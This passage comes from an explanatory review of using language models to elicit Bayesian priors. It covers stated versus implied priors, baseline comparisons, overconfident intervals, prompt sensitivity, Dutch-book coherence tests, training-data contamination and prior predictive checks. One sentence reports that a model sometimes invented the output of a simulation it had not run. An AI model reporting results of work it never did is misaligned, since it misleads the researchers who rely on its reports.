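They also added expert knowledge to the prompt in plain English, for example that people with an infection wake more often at night. The priors for the three features mentioned in the prompt moved in the right direction. Accuracy improved only slightly, probably because GPT-3.5-turbo had already given those features positive effects.

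### The stated prior and the prior in use

The prior a language model gives when asked may differ from the one implied by its predictions. To check this, Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo made-up cases without outcomes and asked it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would. They fitted a line to each batch of 25 predictions and treated the fitted coefficients as one draw from the implied prior. They collected five batches for each of the 100 phrasings, which gave them 500 draws.

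They compared these draws with the stated prior using the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary infections. The priors the model used in its predictions were often centred near zero, so they reflected less knowledge about the features than its stated priors did. Li and colleagues found a similar gap for coins, where a model's estimate of the bias and its next-flip probability could depend on different evidence.

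Poor arithmetic might explain part of the difference, because a model that can't apply known coefficients correctly will seem to use the wrong ones. Even with the synthetic equation in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo calculated its values badly and tended to avoid negative answers.

When the prompt included 25 real cases, GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions stayed roughly linear for only two of the four public datasets. For diabetes, the fitted coefficients matched a Bayesian update of the prior the model was using, but for heart disease they didn't. This favours eliciting a prior from the model over having it predict in context, at least for a model of that generation.

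Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, show that newer models have become much better at updating a prior. They invented protein classes and laboratory tests, gave the models the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and asked for a posterior after each result. Without reasoning, the models were far from the correct answer after a few results. With reasoning, they came very close whenever the answer had an exact formula. When the answer required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up the output of a simulation it hadn't run, but with access to Python it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the reference answer. In that case the model was using ordinary software for the update, so it now matters less whether an analyst asks the model for the posterior or computes it separately. The tests supplied the prior, so the quality of an elicited prior matters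 as much as before.

### Stronger competition

A standard normal prior is a weak baseline because it allows for large effects. When most effects are small, noise in a small dataset can then distort the estimates too much. An adaptive prior is also centred on zero, but the data determine its width. Zou and Liu compared elicited priors with both. The table gives the typical prediction error with 20 training cases, in standardised units.

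| Problem | Standard normal | Best prior centred on zero | Elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated prices | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California housing, real prices | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

On the diabetes data, which *AutoElicit* also covers, the elicited prior reduced the error by 13% relative to the standard normal prior, but by less than 1% relative to the adaptive one. So some of the reported gains from elicitation may come from a poor choice of baseline. On real California prices, the elicited prior did much worse than the best adaptive one because of a few extreme test cases. On test cases within the range of the training data, it did better than every other prior tested.

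They then used a fixed rule to select 18 more problems and elicited priors for them from the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 20 training cases, the elicited prior was better than the best competitor on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and was worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions had nothing to do with how the data were generated, so no expert could have done well on them.

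One reason for the errors is that the language models seem to estimate something slightly different from the coefficient. In a regression for house prices, the coefficient for the number of rooms is the effect of an extra room when floor area stays the same. The language models tended to give the overall effect of an extra room, which is larger because houses with more rooms are usually bigger. Asking more explicitly for the effect with other features held fixed didn't solve the problem.

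Elicited priors look better for single quantities. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) collected priors from six models for 178 statistics from data on jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five observations. With five observations, using a prior from OpenAI's o4-mini gave a more accurate estimate than using a flat prior about 70% of the time in each field. With 30 observations, this share was 82% for company finance but only 50% for health, where the prior no longer helped.

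### How wide the priors should be

A Beta prior that is as accurate as five observations should have a strength of about five. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, collected Beta priors for 25 proportions from several models and found that strength depended more on the model than on the question. GPT models gave stronger priors than Llama models, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave an α of 1,000 or more. In a separate test on December weather in 25 cities, many priors fitted so badly that a simple statistical model with the minimum of two observations did better.

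Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured the overconfidence directly in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* by asking eleven models for 95% intervals around 400 population statistics. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models were more accurate, and Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

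If the errors are normally distributed, coverage of 44% means that the stated standard deviations are about 3.4 times too small. Correcting this would reduce the strength of a Beta prior from 100 to about 8. Hobor and colleagues used a similar correction, called conformal prediction, which widens new intervals according to the errors on questions with known answers. It brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but the questions with known answers must be comparable to the new ones.

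Asking a model for a cautious prior is less reliable. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for moderately informative and weakly informative sets of priors for heart disease and the strength of concrete. In the moderately informative sets, every model got the direction of every effect right. For heart disease, all three expressed more confidence in their moderate priors, but the weak priors from Claude and Gemini fitted the data better. ChatGPT's weak priors were too wide to be much use. None of the priors significantly improved predictions, as expected with datasets of that size.

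Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem either. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrases and even companies, and that averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using a single one. Treating the answers as independent also makes the prior too narrow. If a model answers Beta(7, 3) twenty times, adding up the counts gives Beta(140, 60), as if the researcher had seen 200 flips. The mixture in *AutoElicit* avoids this mistake because adding more phrasings doesn't automatically make it narrower, but it can't remove an error that all the phrasings share.

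### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a prompt can act as a prior. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. Predictions from the same points improved when the prompt named the correct type of curve and got worse when it named the wrong type. A researcher whose prompt describes a relationship as linear or increasing has therefore already supplied some of the prior.

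The predictions also depended on whether the model gave all the heights in one reply or was queried separately for each. In a single reply, later values built on earlier ones, so the curves were smoother but fit the observed points less closely. With separate queries, a warning that the data didn't determine the curve made the predictions vary more where the points left the curve more uncertain. The warning had much less effect when the model gave all the heights in one reply.

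As Lei and Cooper added points, the models' confidence first fell and then recovered. A surprising observation can make a Bayesian less certain, so the fall isn't necessarily a failure. For example, observing one head raises the standard deviation of a Beta(1, 9) prior from 0.09 to 0.11. The final predictions also depended on the order of the points, which is harder to excuse because the order carried no information about the curve.

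Filbry and colleagues compared separate and joint forecasting questions about real events in politics, economics, technology and culture, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They tested whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone who buys a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices spends $1.10 and gets back at most $1.

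Three checks tested whether a model's probabilities for exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to one, whether it rates a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether it gives two descriptions of the same event the same probability. Each check used ten scenarios. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios failed for nearly every combination of model and check. When the same questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B failed one.

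These probabilities are coherent enough to serve as beliefs within one conversation, but answers from separate conversations may not fit a single distribution. Thirty scenarios are a small sample, and a count of failures doesn't show how large the inconsistencies were. A model's answers can also add up to one and still be badly wrong. It seems sensible to elicit all the priors for an analysis with several related quantities in one conversation, then repeat the whole conversation with different wording.

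### Counting the data twice

A model may have been trained on the dataset that the researcher wants to analyse. The elicited prior then already includes the evidence, and updating on the same data counts it twice. Suppose a dataset contains three heads in ten flips. Starting from a uniform prior, the correct posterior is Beta(4, 8), with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the model has learned from these flips and the elicited prior is Beta(4, 8), the researcher's update gives Beta(7, 15), with a standard deviation of 0.10. The credible interval is about a quarter narrower, with no new data.

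Holding back part of the data won't reveal the problem if the model was trained on that part too. This can happen with popular datasets. Selby and colleagues showed models a single row of data without column names and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 identified six of eleven datasets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified five.

Using private or very recent data is the best protection against the model having already seen the data. Zou and Liu assembled 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to have seen. The model's prior still reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 training cases, though the advantage was gone by 100. The model had presumably learned from older sales, which is legitimate because a prior should contain knowledge from other data.

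When Zou and Liu hid the names of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a standard normal prior every time, and Gemini's means were at or near zero. The models therefore needed the names, but this test doesn't show whether they used them to recall the dataset or to reason about the subject. For a better test of reasoning, Zou and Liu made up three problems from known formulas, such as the one for the pressure drop in a pipe, without revealing the formulas. Gemini got the sign of every real effect right and gave irrelevant features a mean of exactly zero, but its effect sizes were off.

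### Checks before relying on a prior

To check for stability, a researcher can elicit the prior with several phrasings of the prompt and run the analysis with each resulting prior. If the conclusion changes, the prior is too fragile to use, but agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy because the errors from different phrasings are so similar. The prompts, answers and exact model version are also worth saving. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) records only the model families and warns that querying the same families later won't reproduce its priors.

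Another check is prior predictive simulation. The researcher draws parameters from the prior, generates artificial data from them and checks whether the data are plausible. This catches gross mistakes, such as entering the centre of a log-normal prior in ordinary units instead of on a logarithmic scale, which the prompt in *OpenEstimate* warns against. A model that enters 30 for a price of 30 dollars gives the prior a median of about ten trillion dollars. *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, a tutorial for the statistical language R, covers these simulations and sensitivity analysis, which repeats the analysis under different priors.

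Simulation can also reveal a conflict between the prior and the real data. Under Beta(7, 3), only 5% of simulated sets of ten flips have three heads or fewer, so three heads in the real data would be a warning. But ten flips are too few to expose an overconfident prior such as Beta(50, 50), under which 18% of simulated sets have three heads or fewer. The Bayes factor doesn't expose the problem either, since after three heads in ten flips it favours Beta(50, 50) over the uniform prior by 1.3 to 1, although Beta(50, 50) gives the worse estimate.

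Repeating the analysis with a weak default prior shows how much the elicited prior matters. With three heads in ten flips, the estimate is 0.48 under the elicited Beta(50, 50) prior and 0.33 under a uniform prior, so most of the difference between the observed frequency of 0.30 and the elicited estimate comes from the language model's prior. In a regression, the comparison should include both an adaptive prior and a standard normal prior.

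A researcher who can't decide between the elicited prior and the default can mix them and update the weights with the data. Zou and Liu found that the mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best available choice in 40 comparisons on outside data, whereas a rule for accepting or rejecting the elicited prior outright was up to 13.9% worse. For the coin, an equal mixture of Beta(50, 50) and the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.42 after three heads in ten flips, which is still too high. After 30 heads in 100 flips, the weight on Beta(50, 50) falls to about 9% and the estimate falls to 0.31.
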